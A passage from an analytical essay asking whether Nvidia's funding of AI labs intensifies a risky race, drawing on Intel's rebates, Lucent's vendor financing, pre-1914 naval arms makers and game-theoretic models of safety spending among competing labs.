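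Other customers had terms like Dell's. According to the Commission, Hewlett-Packard (HP) got rebates on condition that it bought at least 95% of the processors for its business desktops from Intel. The figure for the Japanese firm NEC was 80%. Intel also paid HP, Acer and Lenovo to delay particular computers with AMD processors. HP had to delay its first AMD business desktop in Europe by six months, and could then sell such machines only directly and only to small and medium-sized companies.

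Intel paid some of the largest PC makers, including direct competitors of one another, and wanted each to give AMD less business. The payments grew as AMD's products improved. Helping weaker PC makers doesn't explain this pattern, which fits the second explanation for Nvidia's investments, keeping customers from rival chips. Nvidia's demand for near-exclusivity in Ohio resembles what Intel sought with its payments.

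#### What the courts decided

The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in May 2009. Intel denied wrongdoing and argued in its reply that the Commission was punishing innovation, risk-taking and strong price competition (Intel, 2009).

Intel won most of its case. The General Court upheld the Commission's decision in 2014, but the EU's highest court sent the case back in 2017. In 2022 the General Court annulled the findings on rebates and the whole fine, and the higher court confirmed this in October 2024 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment by the General Court*, 2024). Much of the argument concerned a test of whether a competitor as efficient as Intel could have matched the rebates. The Dell calculation above is a rough version of that test. The courts found faults in how the Commission had applied it, but they did not find that the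 rebates were harmless.

The ruling against the payments for delaying AMD computers stood, and the Commission set a new fine of €376 million for them in 2023. In December 2025 the General Court reduced it to €237 million, because the payments affected relatively few computers and some were more than a year apart. The judges still described the payments as part of a strategy to exclude AMD, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Microprocessors market* (2025).

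*Intel saga may finally be at an end*, an analysis by the law firm Macfarlanes, concludes that the European Commission must now, in effect, run an economic test before condemning a loyalty rebate that the supplier defends. A payment to delay a competitor's product is much easier to condemn.

The Los Angeles Times' *Dell agrees to pay $100 million to settle SEC fraud claims* (2010) reported that, in America, Dell paid $100 million and Michael Dell paid $4 million to settle the SEC's case. Neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Dell (2010). The details of the negotiations therefore come from a complaint that no court tested, although many rest on emails from the time.

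#### What became of the computer makers

Intel's early policy upset large PC makers, including Compaq and IBM. Compaq merged with HP in 2002, and IBM sold its PC business to Lenovo in 2005. HP overtook Dell as the largest PC maker in late 2006, soon after Dell lost much of the money it had been getting from Intel, though Dell had other problems by then.

The two periods give some support to premise 1. When Intel sold to hundreds of computer makers and no rival's processors were as good, it gave its biggest buyers a 5% discount. When it faced a few very large buyers and a strong competitor, AMD, Dell's extra rebates reached 28% of its purchases. Both the buyers and the competition had changed, so it is hard to say how much each mattered. But Dell was already huge in 2002, when its rebates were small, which suggests that AMD's processors mattered more. Ellison and Snyder found the same with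 antibiotics, where drugstore chains got a discount only if there was a competing supplier.

Switching suppliers was also easier for a PC maker than it is for a lab. AMD's processors ran the same Windows programs as Intel's, so Dell could use them without anyone having to rewrite software. A lab that leaves Nvidia may have to redesign its next model. Nvidia can therefore probably spend less than Intel did to keep its customers, at least until other accelerators become easier to use.

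### Telecom equipment makers and the new carriers

In the late 1990s, telecom equipment makers lent customers very large sums to buy their equipment, which Intel never had to do to sell its processors.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened America's local phone markets to competition, and many new carriers set out to challenge regional monopolies such as Bell Atlantic and SBC. The new carriers had to buy switches and transmission equipment before they had any customers. Lucent, the equipment maker that AT&T had spun off in 1996, and its Canadian competitor Nortel sold them this equipment and lent them the money to pay for it.

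By the end of September 2000, Lucent had committed up to $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees to its customers, almost a quarter of its annual revenue. Nortel had committed about $3.1 billion, of which its customers had borrowed about $1.4 billion.

Neither company dominated its market as Nvidia does. Carriers could also buy from Cisco, Alcatel and others, and suppliers competed for orders partly by offering generous loans. This competition probably made the loans riskier, because a supplier that lent only to financially sound carriers could lose sales to a less strict rival.

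#### Why they lent

A supplier can profit from lending to a customer that may fail, as with Nvidia's investments in labs, because the equipment costs the supplier less to make than the amount it lends. Lucent could therefore accept a much higher risk of default than a bank lending cash could. It could also usually report the full price of the equipment as revenue before the customer repaid the loan.

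A supplier that finances its customers can be tempted to push them to buy equipment before they need it. The best evidence comes from Lucent's dealings with Winstar, a carrier that connected office buildings by rooftop radio links. In 1998 Lucent agreed to finance up to $2 billion of Winstar's purchases. Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, after Lucent refused to lend it more, and its trustee sued Lucent. The bankruptcy court found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment long before Winstar needed it, so that Lucent could meet its own sales targets. A federal appeals court upheld the main part of the ruling in 2009, and Lucent had to return, with interest, about $188 million that Winstar had repaid shortly before it failed.

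Lucent wanted to make sales early. Nothing in the case suggests that it was trying to build up challengers to the regional phone companies so that it could bargain better with them. The regional companies were among Lucent's most important customers, and AT&T had given up its equipment business partly to keep their trust. Lending to their challengers put some of that trust at risk.

#### What followed

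For a few years the equipment loans helped make local phone service more competitive. The new carriers had around 8% of America's local phone lines by the end of 2000, up from almost nothing in 1996. The loans sped up the boom but didn't start it, since the carriers got most of their money from bonds, shares and banks.

The carriers failed when investors stopped funding them. NorthPoint, Teligent, Rhythms and Winstar all filed for bankruptcy in 2001, and another phone company bought Winstar's business for a little over $40 million. Suppliers lost both the money they had lent the carriers and the carriers' future orders, and had to compete with second-hand equipment from the failed carriers. Even financially sound phone companies cut their spending. Lucent's revenue fell from about $34 billion in financial year 2000 to about $12 billion two years later. It merged with Alcatel in 2006, and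 Nortel went bankrupt in 2009.

The regional companies fared much better because they had paying customers and could fund themselves. By early 2006, SBC had bought AT&T and Verizon, the former Bell Atlantic, had bought MCI. AT&T and MCI had been their two strongest competitors. The lending had made competition more even while money was plentiful, but the challengers that depended on it were the first to fail when it ran out.

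AI labs differ in the same way. Google and Meta can pay for chips out of their profits, while OpenAI and the newer labs need outside money. If investors lost confidence in AI, the labs that rely on Nvidia's support would be in trouble first. The race might then become much less even, whichever lab had the best model.

Nvidia is far safer financially than Lucent was. Its neocloud commitments and guarantees total about $150 billion, or around 41% of its annual revenue, which is a larger share than Lucent's loans were. But Nvidia earns that amount in operating income in about six months, while Lucent's commitments equaled several years of profit. Lucent couldn't afford to keep supporting its customers through a slump, but Nvidia could do so for the labs if it wanted to.

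### Naval arms makers before 1914

Critics accused naval arms firms of frightening governments into an arms race as well as profiting from it, which goes further than anything said about Lucent.

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much more powerful than earlier ones that every navy had to start building again. Britain's large lead in older ships now counted for less, and Germany had a chance to catch up. Vickers and Armstrong supplied the British navy with heavy guns, armour and whole ships. Krupp made the German navy's heavy guns and, with one other firm, its armour.

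These firms were powerful within their own countries, but no single supplier armed both sides. Britain and Germany each bought mainly from domestic firms, so Vickers could not keep the Anglo-German race close by selling to Germany. However, armour makers from Britain, Germany, France and the United States pooled their patents through a jointly owned company, Harvey United Steel. Krupp also licensed its method of hardening armour to its competitors, so it earned something from foreign battleships too.

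#### The Mulliner affair

The best-known case of a supplier stirring up the race involved H. H. Mulliner, who ran the Coventry Ordnance Works, rather than any of the three large firms. The Works had been set up by three British shipbuilding and steel companies to break Vickers and Armstrong's hold on heavy naval guns. It had an expensive new factory and few orders.

From 1906, Mulliner warned the British government that Krupp was greatly expanding its capacity to make heavy guns and their mountings. If he was right, Germany could build battleships faster than its published programme implied. In March 1909 he repeated this to ministers in person. The Cabinet was already divided over whether to order four or six new battleships that year. The navy minister, Reginald McKenna, told Parliament that Germany might have 17 ships of the new type by the spring of 1912. Newspapers and the opposition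 took up the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait", and the government eventually ordered all eight.

In April 1912 Germany had nine such ships in service, counting battlecruisers, which were faster and more lightly armoured. The four extra British ships cost about £8 million.

Mulliner had a financial interest in the scare, but he may not have caused it. The navy had other sources of information on Krupp and the German shipyards. Germany had also given shipyards contracts for some vessels before its parliament voted the money, so British suspicions had some basis. Mulliner did not gain from the affair. His company continued to get few orders until it replaced him with a former naval officer, and he then told his story in letters to *The Times*.

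Mulliner influenced the race through information, which contest models of suppliers usually leave out. A supplier can increase orders without offering a discount by persuading one competitor that another is about to pull ahead. An AI chip supplier would be better placed to do this than Mulliner was, because it sees the forecasts and orders of several labs. A hint that a competitor had doubled its order might be enough. No public evidence shows that Nvidia has done this, and a lab that discovered its supplier was sharing its plans would have a strong reason to buy elsewhere.

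#### South America's battleships

South America came closer to having one supplier for several competitors. In 1907 Armstrong and Vickers began building two dreadnoughts for Brazil, when few large navies had any. Argentina felt threatened and ordered two from American shipyards. Chile then ordered its own from Armstrong, which was now selling battleships to two of the three rivals.

Armstrong gained from every step, and none of the three countries could have taken part without foreign shipyards. But Brazil had its own reasons for rebuilding its navy, and Argentina's response didn't depend on any British salesman. By 1913, Brazil could no longer afford a third ship it had ordered from Armstrong, and the Ottoman Empire bought it for its naval rivalry with Greece. When war broke out in August 1914, the British government seized the ship before the Ottomans could collect it. A government can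 decide who gets the products of a supplier on its territory, even if the supplier has promised them to someone else.

#### The Senate investigation

After the First World War, many people came to believe that arms makers had helped cause it. In 1934 the United States Senate set up a special committee to investigate the munitions industry, chaired by Senator Gerald Nye. Over two years it held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 witnesses.

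The Nye Committee found that American firms had paid what amounted to bribes to win foreign orders, sold to both sides of disputes and lobbied against limits on arms. It also found that Electric Boat, an American submarine maker, had divided up markets with Vickers. Earlier, three American shipbuilders had paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to attend the 1927 Geneva naval conference, which failed to agree on limits. The arrangement became public when he later sued them for more money.

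The committee reported, however, that the evidence did not support the popular conclusion that munitions makers had started wars on their own. The committee still considered it dangerous to leave self-interested companies free to "goad and frighten nations into military activity". Four of its seven members wanted the government to own most of the industry.

These findings are only indirect evidence about the race before 1914. The committee could force American companies to hand over their files, but not Krupp or Armstrong, and most of what it uncovered about arms sales dated from after the war. Its best evidence shows that suppliers tried to influence governments, but it is much weaker evidence of whether governments would have acted differently without them.

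#### What historians make of it

In a 1930 study of German naval policy, the German historian Eckart Kehr argued that the fleet rested on a bargain between heavy industry, which wanted orders, and landowners, who wanted tariffs on grain. Krupp's support for the early Navy League, which campaigned for a larger fleet, fits his account.

Later historians have mostly been more sceptical. Clive Trebilcock, in *The Vickers Brothers* (1977), portrayed Vickers as an engineering company that depended on a single powerful customer at home and had little say over that customer's policy. Michael Epkenhans reached a similar view of Krupp, which often had bad relations with the navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, because he thought its prices were too high. David Stevenson, in *Armaments and the Coming of War* (1996), traced the growth in armaments mainly to governments reacting to diplomatic crises and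 to each other.

After 1912, Germany began to put its army first and the naval race slackened, even though Krupp and the shipyards had built up capacity and wanted it to continue. This supports the sceptics, because suppliers should have been able to prevent the slowdown if they had been driving the race. They probably had more influence on the timing and size of particular orders, as in 1909, than on whether the two countries competed at all.

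Labs have less control over Nvidia than governments had over firms such as Vickers and Krupp, because no single lab is as important to Nvidia as those governments were to their suppliers. Britain could refuse to buy from Mulliner's company until it changed its management, and Germany could threaten to make its own armour. But navies spent taxpayers' money, while labs must persuade investors or customers to pay for each new round of chips.

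### Who evened out the race, and who started it

Intel appears twice in the comparison because it treated its customers so differently in the two periods:

| | Was the supplier dominant? | Means of support | Effect on rivalry between customers | Did it cause the race? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, early 1990s | Yes | Cheap motherboards, small volume discounts, advertising rebates | Small makers could keep up with large ones | No, but it made it more intense |
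| Intel, 2002–06 | Yes, with a strong competitor | Rebates for buying little or nothing from AMD | Favoured some of the largest makers | No, it was protecting its sales |
| Lucent and Nortel | No | Loans and guarantees | More even until 2001, then less | No, but it made the boom larger |
| Naval arms makers | At home, but not across both sides | Warnings, lobbying and exports | Small between Britain and Germany, larger in South America | Mostly no, though it may have added orders |

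Intel's early policy is the strongest support for premise 2, that a supplier has the means to help laggards. It worked because any computer maker could buy the same motherboard at a similar price, and because the parts were most of what a PC maker needed to compete. xAI's experience suggests that chips are a smaller part of what makes a lab successful. An open-weight model may be closer to Intel's motherboard, since it gives a weaker company a nearly finished product.

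The support for premise 3 is weaker. Some suppliers did help customers that were behind, but the evidence suggests that each did so to increase sales rather than to keep its customers evenly matched. Help of this kind lasts only as long as it produces sales. Intel turned to its biggest customers once AMD had better processors, and Lucent stopped lending to Winstar when the loans began to look hopeless. If TPUs and other custom accelerators keep improving, Nvidia may have to spend more of its money on keeping large labs as customers, and have less reason to support small ones.

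None of these suppliers started the competition between its customers. A common standard let hundreds of firms make PCs, an act of Congress created the new phone carriers, and Germany's leaders decided to build a fleet. Frontier labs also had their own reasons to race before Nvidia began investing heavily in them. So removing the supplier's influence would not have ended any of these races, although smaller loans to phone carriers and less alarm about the German fleet in 1909 might have made those two races slower and cheaper.

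## What closer and more numerous rivals do to safety spending

A supplier that speeds up the AI race makes it more dangerous only if labs end up with less time or money for safety. Premise 5 is that they do. Testing this premise requires separating two ways Nvidia can change the race. It can add a competitor, by funding a new lab or keeping a weak one in business, or it can narrow the gap between existing labs by helping the runner-up.

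### Trading safety for speed

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

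A larger μ makes skill matter more. If μ is 1, a team can make up for any lack of skill by dropping precautions. If μ is 8, dropping all of them makes up for only an eighth of the range of skill.

The teams also differ from ordinary competitors in how much they mind losing. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

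When everyone knows everyone's capability, only the runner-up can threaten the leader. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The runner-up can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The highest safety level at which the runner-up gains nothing by undercutting the leader is

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

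At an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.6 has a 60% chance of building a safe AI, and one ahead by 0.1 has a 10% chance. The number of teams affects safety only through the size of the lead, which tends to be smaller when there are more teams. If μ is 1, the average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. In this version of the model, a supplier could fund any number of teams far behind the top two without making the leader less careful, but helping the runner-up would make it less careful.

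The number of teams affects safety more directly when teams know less about capabilities. If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety from s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/n, because the team might have won anyway with a safer AI. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so safety falls as more teams join.

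With an enmity of 1, the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Importance of skill (μ) | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 8 | 2 | 0% | 2.1% | 12% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 1.6% | 27% |

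More teams usually mean more risk, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals.

Knowing more about rivals also tends to make the race more dangerous. A chip supplier that let labs see each other's orders could therefore make them less careful. But each team in this model chooses its safety level only once, so it can't see a rival being careful and become more careful in response.

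### More labs sharing the same resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between safety and speed, which makes it more likely to be first. If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

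A much simpler example shows why. Suppose each lab's chance of winning is its share of the labs' total progress, as in a Tullock contest. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the fraction of its budget that the lab spent on safety, and a lab earns money only by winning with a safe AI. If a lab's chance of winning is p, it does best by spending this fraction on safety:

$$\frac{1}{2-p}$$

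A lab that was almost certain to win would spend nearly everything on safety, and one with almost no chance would spend half. In the uneven races below, the leader makes three times as much progress as a laggard for the same spending on speed:

| Labs in the race | Leader's safety share | Each other lab's safety share | Chance that the winner's AI is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, uneven | 75% | 60% | 70% |
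| Two, even | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Three, one leader and two laggards | 68% | 57% | 63% |
| Three, even | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Five, even | 56% | 56% | 56% |

Closing the gap between two labs reduces the chance of a safe AI by only 3 percentage points, because the leader becomes less careful while the lab that was behind becomes more careful. Adding a third equal lab reduces that chance by 7 points, because every lab becomes less likely to win.

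The gap matters far more in Armstrong and colleagues' model because the highest score always wins. A team just behind can win the whole prize by cutting safety slightly, whereas the same cut in the simpler example would only slightly improve its odds. So a close race is most dangerous when a small lead decides who wins. A small lead seems unlikely to decide the AI race while customers can easily switch to a better model a few months later, but it could if the leading lab's AI began to speed up its own research.

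Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, firms no longer expect to gain from achieving AGI. They expect to lose from it but race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI safer depends on the same critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms have room to spend more on both safety and speed, while above it they make AGI more dangerous.

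During a shortage, the effect of Nvidia supplying a new frontier lab depends on where the chips come from. If Nvidia takes them from existing frontier labs, it divides the same resources among more competitors, which makes the race more dangerous in the model. If it takes them from buyers outside the race, the labs as a group have more to spend on both speed and safety. The critical number of labs depends on how valuable and how dangerous AGI would be, so it is hard to say whether five is already too many.

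### Why three labs might race through in 18 months

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much competition speeds up development. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule held all three to the pace that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

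Only the second pair of numbers is a result. Gan took the first pair from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and built the model around it:

| Where the numbers come from | What they are |
|---|---|
| The scenario | Three companies, 18 months at full speed, a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a 40% chance under stricter safety rules |
| Gan's assumptions | Racing labs use 50% of their computing power for capability research and 5% for safety; total computing power doubles every six months; the prize for leading is half of the industry's value |
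| Values fitted to match | How much an early arrival improves a lab's odds, and how quickly safety research reduces the danger |
| Results | The pace and risk under a common rule, or with a different number of labs |

In the fitted model, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize against a rival by 2.5. Gan chose that value because it makes three labs settle on 50% research.

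The labs race because delay costs each of them more than it costs the group. Slowing down gives safety research more time to reduce the danger. Under a common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the total hazard, the monthly risks added together, by at least 0.25%. A lab deciding by itself needs a reduction of

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate of 0.25%, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, the first term is 0.75%, because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. Competition for the prize adds 7.5%. A racing lab therefore accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the hazard by about 8.3%, 33 times what the group would require.

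The labs devote 5% of their computing power to safety in both cases, but the race leaves them less time for safety research. They learn nearly four times as much about safety in 69 months as they do in 18. This supports premise 5 if safety spending includes time as well as computing power.

Under the common rule, labs use only 0.06% of their computing power for capability research, which looks close to a halt. They still finish in under six years because their total computing power grows about 2,900-fold in that time. If the supply of chips grew more slowly, they would take much longer.

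| Situation | Capability research | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs, a head start matters half as much | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| Three labs, a head start matters twice as much | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs, common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own computing power, whereas firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model divide a fixed total. In both models, more labs make the race more dangerous. Gan's main version assumes that the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab adds its own danger, labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises as the number of labs grows from one to five.

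All the labs in Gan's model are identical, so it can't directly show what happens when the gap between them closes. But the number of labs isn't the only thing that matters in the model. Halving the value of a head start has about the same effect as removing one of three labs.

The results also depend heavily on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. If it is 25%, a common rule cuts it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Below about 12%, no value for the head start makes labs choose 50% research. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5–10%, but argues that the model's figure should be higher because it applies only to a fast takeoff.

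#### What happens if labs publish everything

If every lab published its capability findings at once, the labs in Gan's model would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. No lab could get ahead, so racing would no longer improve a lab's odds of winning the prize. Removing that incentive alone would cut research to 0.33% of computing power and the chance of catastrophe to 12%.

The labs would slow down further because they would all work from the same findings. One lab's extra research would then affect the arrival date and the danger in the same proportion, so a lab could no longer get the full benefit of its own speed while counting only a third of the danger.

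This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous. But in their model, teams learn how capable a rival is without gaining its abilities, so a close rival can still get ahead by cutting safety. In Gan's model, labs share every advance as soon as they make it, so nobody can get ahead.

Nvidia's support for open-weight models falls far short of this. Labs usually release such models after finishing them, so they keep any head start until then. The leading labs also keep much of their research private. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, which could use the published findings too.

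#### When one lab holds back

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are fairly hopeful that a single careful lab could influence its rivals. If it could convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago Harris.

Gan finds a weaker response. If one of three labs slows to the pace that a common rule would set for all three, the other two reduce research from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. Whether rivals slow down at all depends on how large the prize is compared with what each lab would have without it.

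Extra safety spending can even speed up the race. When Gan raised the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the share for capability research rose to 75% and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 54%. For this reason, Gan doesn't expect the White House accord of September 2026, which audits safety without limiting speed, to slow the race. But the shares in Gan's example leave no computing power for paying customers, and the model ignores the money those customers bring in, so it probably exaggerates how much real labs would speed up.

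### When close rivals slow down together

A race between evenly matched firms isn't necessarily fast. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, where 1 is the firms' top speed. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it can happen only while the leading firm is ahead of safety research.

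A firm's profit grows at a rate α as it advances and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival does. What the firms do depends on the danger of racing, λ:

| Danger | What the firms can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting restraint |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not an unconditional race |

Pacing means that firms level on the safety line advance only as fast as safety research does. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

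Between these limits, each firm's choice depends on what it expects from the other. In one example with a danger of 0.9, the leader has a small lead and is level with safety research. If its rival will race regardless, the leader gets 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by holding back until the rival catches up, so it races for a gain of only 1.5%. If it expects the rival to slow down after catching up, it holds back.

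In the pacing equilibrium, the laggard goes at full speed until it has caught up. The leader waits for the laggard, and then both slow down. But if safety research is too far behind, the leader keeps racing. A supplier that helped the laggard wouldn't necessarily make this race more dangerous, and might lead the firms to slow down together sooner.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can see its rival's progress only after six months, and g is one half, the rival could secretly race for those six months and gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten this delay. Transparency helps here, unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because firms can respond to what they see.

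*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a harsher choice, in which a firm that stops developing can never start again. If the firms can see each other stop, they continue developing at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm that always believes its rival is about to stop. These two limits are equal if each step forward raises a firm's profit by the same percentage however far its rival has gone, so two competing firms would then take no more risk than a monopolist.

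Without transparency and trust, the result is much worse. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. The same can happen if each firm thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops. Faster monitoring doesn't always help, because it can tempt a firm to wait for its rival to stop first.

In some models, great danger does not stop a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a higher risk of catastrophe makes labs willing to deploy AI under more conditions in which deployment has negative expected value. The models differ largely in what a lab can achieve by waiting. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader that pauses reduces the danger at once, because the danger depends only on the most advanced firm's position. In a race to deploy first, a lab that waits may only let its rival deploy before it.

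In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can't speed up safety research by spending more on it. The models are therefore more informative about how much time competition leaves for safety than about how labs divide their budgets. They also include only two firms, and each additional lab would also have to notice restraint and respond to it.

### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs.

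Each participant played a company competing with one other company. In every round, both chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever had gone further won a prize of 100 units. A player who won or tied after choosing unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the task. The risk was higher the more often they had chosen it, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

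Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses in advance, and the results supported neither. Participants were no more careful with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The finding about falling behind came from a later, exploratory analysis.

That finding is weak. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34%, which would raise a 50% chance to about 57%. The result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and wasn't significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). Players who had just made an unsafe choice seem to have been slightly more likely to make another the further ahead they were. The data therefore don't fully support the paper's title.

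The other player's last move was a better predictor. If it was unsafe, the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round rose by about 83%, which would turn a 50% chance into 65%. This analysis was also exploratory and can't prove that one player's choice caused the other's, but it suggests that a rival's carelessness may matter more than how close the rival is.

If labs behaved like these participants, helping a laggard might make that lab somewhat more careful. The leader could become less careful, as in the simple two-lab example. Every race had two players, so the experiment didn't test whether the number of competitors matters. The players also risked only their own winnings, while an AI lab can harm people outside the race.

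### Competition among a lab's customers

A different kind of competition can increase safety spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides an AI model and several firms that build on it, such as travel agencies with chatbots. An agency suffers if its chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, so it will pay more for a safer model or do extra safety training itself.

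The provider's safety training helps all of these firms, so it earns more from that training when it has more customers. Suppose firms pay a flat subscription, and the training's value to them grows with the square root of the amount of data. Doubling the number of firms then quadruples the provider's safety training, as long as the firms still do some of their own. With enough customers, the provider does all the safety training.

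Closer competition can instead reduce the provider's spending on safety. When firms sell very similar products, they earn less, and a safer model may be worth less to them. If the firms pay by usage, the provider spends less on safety the more similar their products are. The provider may also spend too little because it bargains with each firm separately and receives only part of the benefit of a safer model.

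Tsoy's result doesn't contradict the race models, because the competing firms in it are a lab's customers rather than other labs. Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so nobody can overtake it while it tests a product. The model covers everyday failures, such as bad advice or offensive answers, but leaves out catastrophic risks. A chip supplier that helped hundreds of start-ups build on existing models might give labs more reason to prevent everyday failures, but funding another frontier lab wouldn't have that effect.

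### What labs actually spend

The best test of premise 5 would be to compare a lab's safety spending before and after a rival caught up. Little public data exists for this comparison, and the 5% in Gan's model is an assumption. The available evidence comes mostly from promises, press reports and company policies.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would give 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that much, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month.

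Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share would have shrunk quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadruples each year. At that rate, it would have grown about 32-fold by the end of 2025, and the promised amount would have been less than 1% of the total.

Competition may also shorten testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to assess new models, after allowing months for earlier ones, and linked this to pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient. Shorter tests could be just as good if software now automates much of the testing, so fewer days alone don't show that testing got worse.

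The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals. It adds that several leading developers have adopted common safety measures, but there is limited evidence on how well these work over time. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competing AI firms largely put off dealing with catastrophic risks, and that start-ups feel extra pressure because investors may leave if growth is too slow. This extra pressure would apply more to OpenAI and the newer labs than to Google or Meta.

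OpenAI's safety policy is more direct evidence that rivals affect a lab's safety decisions. In April 2025 the company wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This resembles the experiment, in which players often followed a rival's unsafe choice with one of their own.

The policy depends on what a rival does, not on how close it is. But a supplier that keeps more labs in the race makes it more likely that at least one will be careless. If each rival independently had a 10% chance of carelessly releasing a system, the chance of at least one such release would be 34% with four rivals and 41% with five.

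## How chip prices and subsidies change safety

A chip supplier affects the race through its prices as well as through the number of labs it keeps in contention. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models labs that buy computing power and divide it between making an AI more capable and making it safer. The price of chips therefore affects both capability and safety in the model.

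### The model

Three equations describe each lab:

$$p = B X_p^{\beta} \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta} \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}$$

A lab uses $X_p$ of its computing power for performance and $X_s$ for safety. Its performance is $p$, and its chance of winning, $q_i$, is its share of all the labs' performance. The odds that it avoids a disaster are $s$, so an $s$ of 9 means nine to one, or a 90% chance.

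A and B measure how good the lab is at producing safety and performance. The exponents are α and β. Using 1% more computing power for safety improves the odds of avoiding a disaster by about α%, and using 1% more for performance raises performance by about β%. The most important number is θ. When performance rises by 1%, these odds fall by about θ%. If θ is negative, more capable systems are easier to make safe.

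A lab earns 1 if it wins and nobody causes a disaster. If a disaster happens, every lab loses an amount d. In the main version of the model, any lab can cause a disaster, and in an alternative version only the winner can.

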